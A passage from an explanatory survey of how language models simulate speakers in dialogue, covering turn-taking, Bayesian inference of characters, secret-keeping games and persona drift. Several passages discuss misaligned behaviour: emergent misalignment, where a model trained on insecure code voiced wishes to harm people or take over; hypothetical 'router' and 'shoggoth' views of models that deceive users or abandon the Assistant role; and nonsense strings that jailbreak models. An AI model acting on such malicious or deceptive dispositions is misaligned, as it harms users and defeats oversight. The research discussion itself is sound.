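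Avsian and colleagues also tested steering, which here means adding the direction to a model's activations while it generates replies. In 250 new contexts, replies averaged 24.9 words without steering, 10.4 words with steering towards a change of speaker, and 71.3 words with steering the opposite way.

The turn-boundary direction may affect more than where a reply stops. The researchers used a separate method to steer the model towards a particular kind of reply, such as a question or an explanation. When they also used that direction to shorten explanations, the share of replies that counted as explanations fell from 0.76 to 0.28.

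The implications for models that read only text are less clear. The researchers describe the direction as working from content alone, rather than from pauses, but the models were built to process speech, and their activations may carry intonation that a transcript lacks. In a test of steering towards a kind of reply, success fell from 0.65 to 0.58 when the model had only text, but that test did not involve the turn-boundary direction. TurnGPT shows that a model can predict well from words alone where a turn ends, so a text model must compute something related. These results do not show whether it has a single direction that would lengthen or shorten its replies in the same way.

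### What strict alternation hides

With a two-party chat template, the software decides when each of the assistant's turns begins, so the model controls only how long its own turns last. Sacks and colleagues note that turn length is also what varies when two people alternate.

Ordinary conversation between two people is looser than this. A speaker can finish a sentence, wait, and go on if the other person says nothing. In one of the 1974 recordings, a man called Roger adds a remark after nobody else has spoken for 0.9 seconds. An assistant in an ordinary chat cannot do this, because the software does not run the model again until the user sends something. The assistant also has to take a turn after every message. It could in principle leave that turn empty by producing the end-of-turn token immediately, but in most post-training examples the assistant has something to say.

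The assistant in such a chat answers every message because the software gives it a turn after every message, so the transcript gives little evidence about when the model would speak if it could choose. Developers also usually mask the headers in post-training, so this training doesn't teach the model to predict whose turn it is.

*When2Speak* (2026) points out that an assistant in a group conversation should sometimes stay silent even when it knows a useful answer, because speaking would interrupt the others or duplicate someone's role. To train models for this, it provides invented group conversations in which an AI participant explicitly chooses to speak or stay silent. It also describes an earlier benchmark of about 120,000 such choices, drawn from sources that include real meetings and the television series *Friends*, and reports that models needed explicit training to choose well.

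Models can need that training and still have information about whose turn it is. Without training for the task, Qwen3-14B predicted the next speaker in the AMI meetings better than the human participants did. An assistant could have the same information and still reply out of turn, because post-training has taught it to answer whenever it receives a header. Something similar may explain why assistant models prompted to play the user rarely end the conversation.

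## How a model infers a character from a name and a few lines

When a file ends in "Omar:", the next words depend on what sort of person Omar is, and the file may not describe his character directly. It has his name, a few of his lines and perhaps a stage direction. A human reader would form an impression of him from these. According to a widely held account, language models do the equivalent by inferring what kind of speaker would have produced the text so far and predicting what such a speaker would write next.

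### Weighing up possible characters

The account can be put as a formula:

P(next line | text) = Σc P(c | text) P(next line | c, text)

Here c ranges over possible characters. The weight of a character, P(c | text), is the probability that this character is speaking. The other factor is the probability that this character would produce the line. Bayes' rule updates the weights after each new line. It multiplies each character's weight by the probability that the character would have said the line, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

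Suppose that Omar is equally likely to be earnest or a joker, and that his first line is an apology. An earnest Omar would say these exact words with probability 0.02, and a joker with probability 0.005. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.01 and 0.0025, which rescale to a 0.8 probability that he is earnest and 0.2 that he is a joker. If an earnest Omar would joke in his next line with probability 0.1, and a joker with probability 0.7, the predicted chance of a joke is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22.

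The table continues the example for one more line, with the same chances of joking throughout.

| Omar's lines so far | Weight of the earnest Omar | Weight of the joker | Chance that he jokes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40% |
| An apology | 0.80 | 0.20 | 22% |
| An apology, then a joke | 0.36 | 0.64 | 48% |
| An apology, then a serious line | 0.92 | 0.08 | 15% |

The last two rows can follow from the same opening. The software draws Omar's second line at random, and that line then becomes evidence about him, so his personality can depend on chance. A joke has only a 22% chance of appearing, but if it does, another joke becomes about three times as likely as it would be after a serious line.

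The model can infer something about Omar from his name before he has said anything. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires modeling Barack Obama, so his name in the label rules out nearly everyone else. "Omar" leaves far more possibilities open, and the model has to use the rest of the file to narrow them down.

The most likely source of a text can be a computer file rather than a person, and the model then continues the file. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting. The model added a closing quotation mark and continued with the technical settings of a programming notebook, as if the request were text stored in one. In another case, a user's whole message to Claude Opus 4.5 was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder. The model answered with many lines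 of code.

The formula describes the model's behaviour, and the network is not known to run it as an algorithm. The law of total probability holds for any way of sorting speakers into kinds, so one could write the same prediction as a mixture of two possible Omars or two thousand. The network outputs only the left-hand side and may never compute a separate weight for each character. A later section looks at what its activations contain. A real model also doesn't have to update as Bayes' rule requires. The formula gives the predictions of an ideal reader, and experiments can show how far a model departs from them.

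### Authors, simulators and role-play

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the person who probably wrote the text, including beliefs and goals. The model can then use these properties in what it generates, much as a writer's intentions shape what the writer says. Andreas was responding to a common argument that a model cannot learn anything about the purposes behind language, because during training it sees only text and gets no direct evidence of what the writers believed or wanted. He made his claim in what he called a narrow sense, about models he considered error-prone.

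A pseudonymous writer called janus developed a similar idea in *Simulators*, an essay from September 2022. Janus argued that GPT models were simulators and that the characters they produced were simulacra. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* explains that janus was arguing against earlier writers on AI safety, who had expected advanced AI to be an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. On this view, a model is like the laws of physics, which apply equally to people with opposite goals and to rocks. Ascribing a character's goals to the model that writes it would therefore be a mistake, like ascribing a person's goals to the laws of physics.

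Shanahan and colleagues took up this vocabulary to describe chatbots, and offered two metaphors. The simpler one is an actor playing a part. It lets people say that a chatbot "believes" something, meaning that the character does. They also use it to explain some mistakes. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might still tell a user that France are the champions. The model is playing a helpful, well-informed person in 2018, who would have given the same answer.

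Shanahan and colleagues also propose a second metaphor, closer to improvised theatre, because the actor metaphor suggests someone who has studied the part in advance. The model has a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, which they call a superposition, and every new line narrows it. The text begins with the developers' description of the assistant, but a long conversation can add to that description or override it, which is how users have led chatbots into roles their developers never intended.

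### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot playing the first part, unlike a person, answers without having settled on an object. Each answer fits the earlier ones and rules out some objects. When the other player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one of those that remain.

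"Role play with large language models" proposes a simple test of whether a chatbot has chosen an object in a game of twenty questions: regenerate its final answer. Someone who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" again, but the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well. The model reads the same text both times, so anything it computed from the earlier lines is also the same. If those computations had picked out one object, the second answer would almost always have named it too.

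The same can happen with facts about a character. A story may have Omar dodge every question about where he was last night. If the file does not contain the answer, the model can write his evasions even though no answer exists, and two continuations of the story can give different answers.

Shanahan and colleagues described the test but did not report any trials. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran several experiments on the same question in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. In the first, they told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They supplied the model's reply, which said it had done so, and then asked whether the number was 1, 2 or another in the range. They asked about each number 200 times, each time in a new conversation. If a player picks a number before hearing the question, the probabilities of "yes" for the ten numbers must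 add up to 1.

Seven models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the oldest and newest of three versions of GPT-4o, never answered yes to any number, so their totals were 0. Three models had totals fairly close to 1: the smallest Llama 3.1 model at 0.98, the middle version of GPT-4o at 1.085 and the largest Llama 3.1 model at 1.195. Models answered yes most often to seven, which is also a common choice when people are asked for a random number.

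A total near 1 is weak evidence that a model has picked a number. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, the total for the middle version of GPT-4o fell from 2.18 for numbers up to 3 to 0.08 for numbers up to 20. At a temperature of 0.1, with numbers up to 10, the total was 0.985, but the model answered yes to seven 89.5% of the time, to six 8.5% of the time, and almost never to any other number. That looks more like a fixed preference for seven than a new choice in each game.

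The totals of 0 also fit the mixture formula poorly. An ideal reader would consider ten possible players, each with a different number in mind, and would predict "yes" to seven as often as players choose seven. The total would be 1 even though the reader never settled on a number. Models that always say no therefore predict an honest player poorly, besides not having a number. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model evaluates each guess on its own, and any single guess is probably wrong. That would produce "no" every time under greedy decoding. But at a temperature of 1, their default, some yeses should still appear. Post-training may explain their absence, since it concentrates probability on a few replies.

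In the second experiment, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini privately chose one of 60 objects and answered up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as "Is it heavier than an elephant?" The researchers counted a contradiction when no object on the list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after an average of 41 questions, and GPT-4o in 173, after an average of 75.

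Huang and colleagues attribute these contradictions mainly to the lack of a fixed object, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. Much of the difficulty must come from making hundreds of comparisons without a mistake.

### Whether hidden reasoning helps

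Reasoning models write private text before they answer, so they can record a secret there. In the number game this made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached a total of 0.64, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini reached 0.205 and 0.030, and Alibaba's QwQ reached 0.005. The models could have passed by picking a number at the start of their reasoning and only then comparing it with the number in the question, but their totals show that they did not usually do this.

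Reasoning helped much more with a magic trick. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers, repeat them to make a row of eight, and then move or remove numbers in a series of steps. One step sets a number aside, and the procedure guarantees that the last number left in the row will match it. At the end, the model had to name both. Without reasoning text, nine of eleven models named a matching pair in fewer than 9 of 150 attempts, and the best, the largest Llama 3.1, in 39. Of the five reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time, o3-mini 145 times, QwQ 135, o1-mini 75 and o4-mini 54.

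The model could have succeeded in these cases without thinking of any numbers when it was told to. The researchers had scripted all its earlier replies, and it had to give both numbers only at the end. A reasoning model could invent four numbers at that point, work through the steps in writing and report a correct pair. Huang and colleagues similarly describe the reasoning text as a scratchpad that serves as a memory.

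To keep a secret over several turns, a model needs to be able to read its earlier reasoning, which chat software usually removes. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conversation alone is not enough. Suppose the secret word in a game of hangman could still be "planet" or "puzzle", and the player asks whether it contains a Z. The correct reply is "no" for "planet" and "yes" for "puzzle". A model that sees only the conversation has the same probabilities for its reply whichever word it chose earlier, because that choice is not in the conversation, so it cannot be right in both cases.

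The argument assumes that the secret can vary while the visible text stays the same. A model that chose "planet" in every game would answer consistently without any memory, and GPT-4o came close to doing this with the number seven. The proof holds for a model that chooses different words in different games.

Baldelli and colleagues also ran the game with four openly available reasoning models. After four turns they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All the candidates fitted the clues, and one was the word the model had revealed. To pass, a model had to confirm that word and reject the rest. In a second task the model played a patient with a secret illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. The table gives the share of 50 games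 that each model passed, first with only the visible conversation and then with all its earlier reasoning as well.

| Model | Hangman, conversation only | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, conversation only | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

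Keeping the reasoning nearly solved the hangman task. It helped less in the patient task, where it made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B, which tended strongly to name the illness openly. Naming it counts as a failure even if the answers are otherwise consistent. The models also failed in different ways. The smaller gpt-oss model usually denied every candidate, including the word or illness it had just revealed in another branch, while the larger one often confirmed several different words in hangman.

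A short note worked about as well as the full reasoning. In one version, the software had the model rewrite a private note after each turn, then showed it the note on the next turn. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth as long as the stored reasoning, and the four models passed between 76% and 100% of hangman games. Four existing chatbot memory systems did not help, because they store what has appeared in the conversation, and the secret word had never appeared there.

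Commercial chatbots behaved in the same way when Baldelli and colleagues tried them in November 2025. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all agreed to host a game, drew blanks for the letters of a word and answered a question about the letter A. Gemini also displayed summaries of its reasoning, which gave the word as "GALAXY" in the first turn. In the second turn, Gemini replied that there was no A, and the summary referred to "JUNGLE" instead.

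### The Assistant as one of the characters

These chatbots claimed to have a word in mind because that is what a person hosting the game would say. Marks and colleagues argue that much of what chat assistants do can be explained this way. Their persona selection model consists of two claims. The first is that a language model learns, in its first phase of training, to simulate many characters drawn from the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. The second is that post-training then refines its model of one of these characters, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character.

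Marks and colleagues cite all three earlier works and do not claim that the idea is new. Their contribution is mostly about training. In their account, training examples are evidence about who is speaking, just as lines in the file are in the mixture formula. To predict what a model will learn from an example, they ask what sort of character would give that response, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

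This kind of inference explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the model does not begin to express these wishes. In another experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds also answered as if the United States had 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century.

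A model can learn how a character behaves from descriptions instead of examples. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but it wrote in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin.

The account also explains why assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have no reason to train for this, but it makes sense if the model builds the Assistant partly from the people in its training text.

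The Assistant can be a slightly different character from one conversation to the next. According to *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, post-training produces a distribution over possible Assistants, and the one a user meets can depend on the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. In the formula, post-training changes the starting weights, and the text then changes them further.

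### What might lie behind the characters

Even if all this is true, the Assistant's traits may not explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues compare several views on this, which differ mainly in whether anything apart from the characters has goals.

On the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator, as janus argued, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. Post-training can still make small changes to the simulator, such as adding a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking. Shanahan and colleagues similarly write that a base model has no "true authentic voice" beneath its roles.

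The router view adds a mechanism that chooses which character appears. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who really does not know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would deceive its users although neither character lies, and studying Alice and Bob would not reveal this. Similarly, a model trained to hold people's attention might learn to switch to whichever character does it best, even if none of them has that aim.

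In other views, another character stands between the model and the Assistant. An actor could be playing the Assistant and might distort the part for its own reasons, as someone playing Hamlet might have the prince call for higher pay for actors. Or the model might be writing a story in which the Assistant appears. If the story is about a good assistant who is gradually corrupted, the Assistant could turn bad without ever having intended to, because the plot leads there.

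The last view is that the model is an agent with aims that may be nothing like a person's. People who hold it often compare the model to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, with the Assistant as its mask. On this view, the model could stop acting as the Assistant in an unusual situation, so the Assistant's good behaviour would guarantee little about what the model would do there.

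Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles the matter, but some of it bears on the extreme views. Outside chats, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do, like the one that turned a request for a poem into part of a programming notebook. A hidden agent with its own aims would presumably pursue them there too, but the researchers saw no sign of this in typical cases.

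Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that the model is a purely neutral simulator. Given the beginning of a set of instructions for producing anthrax, without chat formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. Its preferences also affect what it writes in the user's turn. The operating system view could explain this if the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes, and the shoggoth view could explain it if the model itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences. The two explanations make the same predictions here.

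### How the account could be wrong

Critics can object that the account fits almost any output, because one can always think of a character who would have written it. If training on insecure code had left models as friendly as before, a defender could have said that the Assistant became careless but stayed friendly because most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm.

The formula partly answers this objection. Suppose that before training the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious, a 9% chance of being careless and a 90% chance of being competent and honest. A malicious or careless Assistant would write a particular piece of insecure code with a probability of 50%, and a competent, honest one with a probability of 0.1%. After training on one example of this code, the weights are about 10% malicious, 88% careless and 2% competent and honest. The critic is right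 that carelessness is the more likely explanation, but malice is still about ten times as probable as before. Its probability rises whenever a malicious speaker is more likely to write the code than the average speaker, weighted by the probabilities before training. The account therefore predicts more malicious behaviour than before training, and would have been weakened if such behaviour had stayed the same or fallen.

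It does not predict the size of the rise unless somebody first estimates these probabilities, perhaps from a base model. Marks and colleagues mostly explain already published results, and predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

Critics can make the same objection about mistakes that no person would make. Claude Haiku 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its reasoning that this was right, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Some strings of apparent nonsense also make models comply with harmful requests, although nobody would expect them to persuade a person. Marks and colleagues reply that an author can write a character badly. A character may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know any better. In the arithmetic case, they think the model was combining two incompatible ideas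 of the Assistant, as a character who says no to questions of this type and as one who knows the answer.

Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they make the account hard to disprove, because almost any odd behaviour can be treated as a fault in the portrayal. But if an author put numbers into a character's speech to send coded messages to readers, neither the character nor the author's ignorance would explain the numbers. Similar behaviour from a model, serving a purpose that belongs to no character, would be strong evidence against the account.

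Reinforcement learning might produce such behaviour. Networks that started from random parameters have used it to learn to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human, without seeing any human games. They had no characters to draw on, so they must have learned to pursue victory from the training itself. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, and it could give a language model goals in the same way.

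Marks and colleagues have two main replies. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already had, though they admit the evidence is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The second reply is that training tends to reuse what is already there, as evolution turned the same bones into arms, wings and flippers. A model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can easily use that ability to produce a helpful assistant, and post-training targets behaviour that a person could plausibly show.

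Both replies get weaker as training moves further from ordinary conversation, for example towards running factories or reading industrial sensors. Marks and colleagues report an impression, not a measurement, that the account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. Anthropic's *persona selection model* expresses confidence that the account explains an important part of how assistants behave now, but less confidence that it is complete or will remain accurate. Shanahan and colleagues claimed earlier that the simulator has no goals of its own, but this does not settle the question because they were writing mainly about base models.

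Reinforcement learning could also change the Assistant without creating a second agent behind it. The comparison with evolution allows for this, since a flipper is very unlike an arm even though both developed from the same limb. After enough training, the Assistant might no longer resemble anyone in the text that the model first learned from, and knowing how people and fictional characters behave would then be much less help in predicting what the Assistant does.

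## How well characters stay consistent and distinct over many turns

In experiments, characters often become less stable as a conversation goes on, even though the model has far more evidence about them after a hundred turns than after two. A line can conflict with the character's description or with something the character said earlier, or it can sound like someone else.

Suppose the file about the shop opens with a note that Omar cannot drive. The table shows one failure of each kind.

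| What goes wrong | Earlier in the file | Later line |
|---|---|---|
| Omar contradicts his description | The note says he cannot drive | "I'll drive back and check the lock." |
| Ruth contradicts herself | Ruth says she left at five | "I was still here at six." |
| Mei loses her own voice | Omar talks formally and Mei jokes | "One would hope that the alarm was set." |

Ruth's line doesn't conflict with any description, because the note doesn't include when she left. Mei's line doesn't contradict any fact in the file, but without the label, most readers would think Omar said it.

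Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, turned the first two kinds of failure into scores. They used a language model as a judge, J, which returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they conflict. P is the description, and r₁ to r_T are the character's lines:

prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ), with t running from 1 to T

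line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), with t running from 2 to T and the minimum taken over all earlier lines rᵢ

Each line gets the lowest score from its comparisons with earlier lines, so a single conflict gives it 0. If Ruth has five lines and only the last contradicts another, her line-to-line score is 3/4. During the conversation, the character also answers multiple-choice questions about its description. The answers can reveal a change of belief that no single line shows. Measuring whether voices differ requires methods that compare speakers with each other.

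### Drift in long conversations

Persona drift is the gradual loss of an assigned character. Li, Liu and colleagues made an early measurement of it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, with one turn each per round. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to always reply in French or to be joyful. The researchers wrote 100 instructions, each with a test question and a small program to score the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

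After each conversation, the researchers went back to every round, replaced the partner's message with the test question, and generated a new reply, so the test questions did not affect the conversation itself. Over 200 conversations, the model followed its instruction less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's lines.

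When two models talk, each can make the other less consistent, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) avoided this by fixing the user's messages in advance. They gave seven models eight fictional characters to play, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about things like childhood and favourite food, and in the other half asked for recipes, travel plans and facts.

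A judge model rated every reply for the character's knowledge and style, and for whether it avoided remarks such as saying it was an AI. When the user asked for help with tasks, the ratings had fallen significantly by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the last rounds. Ratings fell less for larger models, but the drop was still significant for the largest ones.

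The researchers also ran the same conversations without assigning a character, to see what the characters were drifting towards. They used a data-mining program to find word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the plain model's, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, the boastful villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. The program found 41% fewer of these patterns by the end of the conversations. The characters had become more like the plain model rather than erratic. When Gemma 3 in the role of Lestat was asked about the most painful way to kill someone, it gave advice on pressure points at the start but refused after 102 rounds.

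### Why characters drift

The simplest explanation is that the description is diluted as the conversation grows. A 200-token description makes up half of a 400-token file but only 0.2% of a 100,000-token file, about the length of the longest conversations in this experiment. All the conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the description was still there, but a lot of other text could also influence what the models wrote.

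Li and colleagues looked for this competition inside a smaller Llama 2 model. For each new token, such a model computes attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much it draws on each earlier token. They tracked the share of attention going to the instruction. In the part of the network they show, this share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a turn and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen a little with every token. Text from the other speaker therefore seems to weaken the instruction more than the model's own text does.

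Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of drift, in which the instruction's activations are vectors within a narrow cone. In a simplified network, the model's own tokens stay close to this cone, while the other speaker's tokens can point elsewhere and widen it. If the other speaker's tokens point in random directions, the cone very probably fills the whole space once their number reaches about four times the number of dimensions. For LLaMA2-chat-70B that is over 32,000 tokens, eight times as many as fit in its context window, so only a partial widening could explain drift within eight rounds. They also report that attention and obedience fell together, which does not prove that one causes the other.

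A different explanation is that a character's own lines become evidence about who is speaking, as Omar's joke did earlier. Suppose now that a description makes the model 98% sure that Omar is gruff and leaves a 2% chance that he is cheerful. A gruff Omar says something cheerful 2% of the time, and a cheerful one 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Omar's lines so far | Weight of the gruff Omar | Chance that his next line is cheerful |
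|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 3% |
| One cheerful line | 62% | 24% |
| Two cheerful lines | 5% | 57% |

Two out-of-character lines can outweigh a character's description, even when the description is still in the model's context. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' conversations, the description made Ethan a sustainability coordinator at a brewery in Wisconsin, where he had lived all his life. In his first line, he said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. His partner asked about a difficult rescue, and he described lowering himself down a cliff to reach a hiker with a broken leg. He soon said he had been with the rescue organisation for more than five years.

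Dilution cannot fully explain why characters fade. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared interviews and task conversations with the same amount of text, characters faded faster in the task conversations. A request for a shortbread recipe resembles the ordinary chats used in post-training, and a helpful answer adds evidence that the speaker is an ordinary assistant. In an interview, the speaker's answers keep adding evidence for the character instead.

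*ContextEcho* (2026) measures how far the Assistant character drifts during long coding sessions. Some of the 23 models tested, which came from ten organisations, drifted substantially, particularly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Coding software often replaces old text with a summary to save space, but this did not reliably restore the character, which suggests that length is not the only problem. The summary may preserve the evidence that caused the drift. However, the models were continuing transcripts supplied by the researchers, so the benchmark does not show how far each would drift in a session of its own. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a similar drift in models' activations, chiefly in conversations about therapy or AI philosophy.

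### Whether the voices stay apart

People also adjust to each other when they talk, for example by matching the length of each other's remarks, so some convergence between speakers is realistic. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) measures whether models converge more than people do. The researchers took two-person conversations from collections of film scripts, American radio interviews and everyday dialogues written by learners of English. After at least five turns, a model took over one speaker's part, and the researchers compared its replies with the original speaker's at the same points.

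They scored the similarity of two turns' lengths, a and b, as 1 − |a − b|/(a + b). A ten-word reply to a twenty-word turn scores 0.67, and a reply of equal length scores 1. They also measured how many of the reply's words had not appeared in the previous turn, how many names it repeated, and how closely it matched the previous turn's use of pronouns, articles and other common function words.

Each measure had 48 comparisons, one for each of 16 models on each of three collections of conversations. Models matched the other speaker's length significantly more than the human did in 62.5% of comparisons, reused the other speaker's words significantly more in 79.2%, and repeated names significantly more in 35.4%. Post-trained models generally adapted to the other speaker less than base models did, which brought them closer to people, but they repeated names too often. In the radio interviews, where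 a short question often gets a long answer, models matched lengths far more than the real speakers did.

These results concern replies to the turn just before, so they don't show two voices gradually merging. Two voices did merge in one of Abdulhai and colleagues' conversations. Deborah, a community liaison in West Virginia, was chatting with Emilia, who kept mentioning the scenery around Duluth. Emilia then called herself a community liaison who found peace in Duluth's parks. Deborah repeated this word for word, which placed her in Duluth instead of West Virginia, and the two went on exchanging nearly the same sentence. Most of these lines agreed with the same speaker's previous line, so a score based on that comparison would largely miss the problem.

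One way to test for distinct voices is to remove the labels and ask who is speaking. In *Speaker Verification in Agent-Generated Conversations*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2024) gave people and ChatGPT two sets of lines and asked whether the same speaker had said both. The lines came from conversations written or spoken by people, including *Friends*, the Harry Potter films and therapy sessions. Half of the pairs had the same speaker, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows accuracy when the judges saw only the speakers' own lines. For ChatGPT, it shows the best result from several ways of prompting.

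| Where the lines of two different speakers came from | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Different sources | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| The same source | 54.9% | 55.8% |
| The same conversation | 73.3% | 49.4% |

The ten human judges, who were not experts, did best when both sets of lines came from one conversation, which ought to be the hardest case. They noticed the shared conversation and concluded that the speakers must be different, not by recognising their voices. Otherwise, neither they nor ChatGPT did much better than guessing. When the judges could read the whole conversation, where other speakers might mention a name, people scored 67.5% and ChatGPT 73.6% on speakers from different sources.

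Readers can have difficulty telling characters apart even in lines by professional screenwriters, as the low scores show, so the same difficulty with generated characters is weak evidence against the model. Yang and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks to recognise speakers and used them to test models playing well-known characters. They used one score to compare a model's lines with the character's real ones, and another to compare the lines that one model wrote for different characters. Models generally failed to reproduce the character's style, and each kept a recognisable style of its own in every role. The models are now old, and they were imitating existing characters, which is harder than inventing two people who merely sound different.

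### How researchers score consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. For the prompt-to-line score, it received only the description and a single line. It flagged the cliff rescue and Ethan's false claim about where he came from. But it accepted his five years with the organisation, because on its own that line suited someone who cared about the environment. Three of his five lines passed, although all five belonged to the wrong life story.

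The judge could also be too strict. Alex, a simulated therapy patient, had imposter syndrome and always put his success down to luck. He told the therapist he felt he was on borrowed time and that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down. Many readers would take this as a good portrayal of imposter syndrome. The judge marked it as inconsistent, on the grounds that Alex should attribute his success to luck and not fear failure.

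Thirty people rated extracts from the conversations as a check on the judge. They agreed with it on 90% of prompt-to-line ratings for simulated students and 75% for casual chat, but on only 50% of the multiple-choice questions in casual chat. They agreed with each other in about 73% of cases. The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages than its tables, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in both versions people agreed with the judge more often, on average, than with one another. This may be due more to differences in how people understand consistency than to the quality of the judge.

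High agreement between raters can also be misleading when most lines are consistent, because two raters who approve of nearly everything will usually agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this with a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For line-to-line ratings in casual chat, raw agreement was 94%, but kappa was 0.47.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had one of their team rate 250 items and compared the ratings with their judge's. The judge agreed with the team member 98% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal. On the five-point scales for character, it gave exactly the same rating 64% of the time and came within a point 94% of the time. Judges are more reliable on whether something definite happened than on how closely a reply fits a character. The developers of the MiniMax-M2 models built their role-play test around mistakes for a similar reason.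 *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that people can agree on whether a character has stepped out of the role or broken the story's logic, but that what makes a good portrayal is a matter of taste.

*SPASM* (2026) does without a judge. It puts the same three questions to a character before the conversation and again during it, for example what motivates the person at this stage of life. Software converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the drift at turn t is the cosine distance between the new answer and the original:

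Drift(t) = 1 − cos(e(rₜ), e(r₀))

Here r₀ is the answer before the conversation, rₜ is the answer at turn t, and e converts an answer into a vector. Identical answers give a drift of 0. The measure takes little compute and is repeatable, but the drift is also 0 if the model portrays the character wrongly from the start and never changes.

Researchers can also make the questions harder. *PICon* (2026) criticises earlier tests for asking unconnected questions, which rarely expose a contradiction. It instead asks a character chains of questions that follow logically from one another. It also checks whether the answers fit real-world facts and whether the character gives the same answer when asked again. *RoleBreak* (2026) tests spoken role-play. One of its conversations, for example, has 35 turns, some of which deliberately put pressure on the role.

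Consistency can rise or fall over the same conversation depending on how it is scored. When Abdulhai and colleagues extended conversations to as many as 300 lines, agreement with the description gradually fell for Llama and Mistral models, while agreement with earlier lines rose. Their explanation is that lines that contradict the description usually agree with each other, as Ethan's stories about rescue work did. The rise in agreement with earlier lines is surprising because each new line gives the next one more to contradict. It could also mean that the judge missed more conflicts as the conversation got longer.

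### Reminders, memory and training

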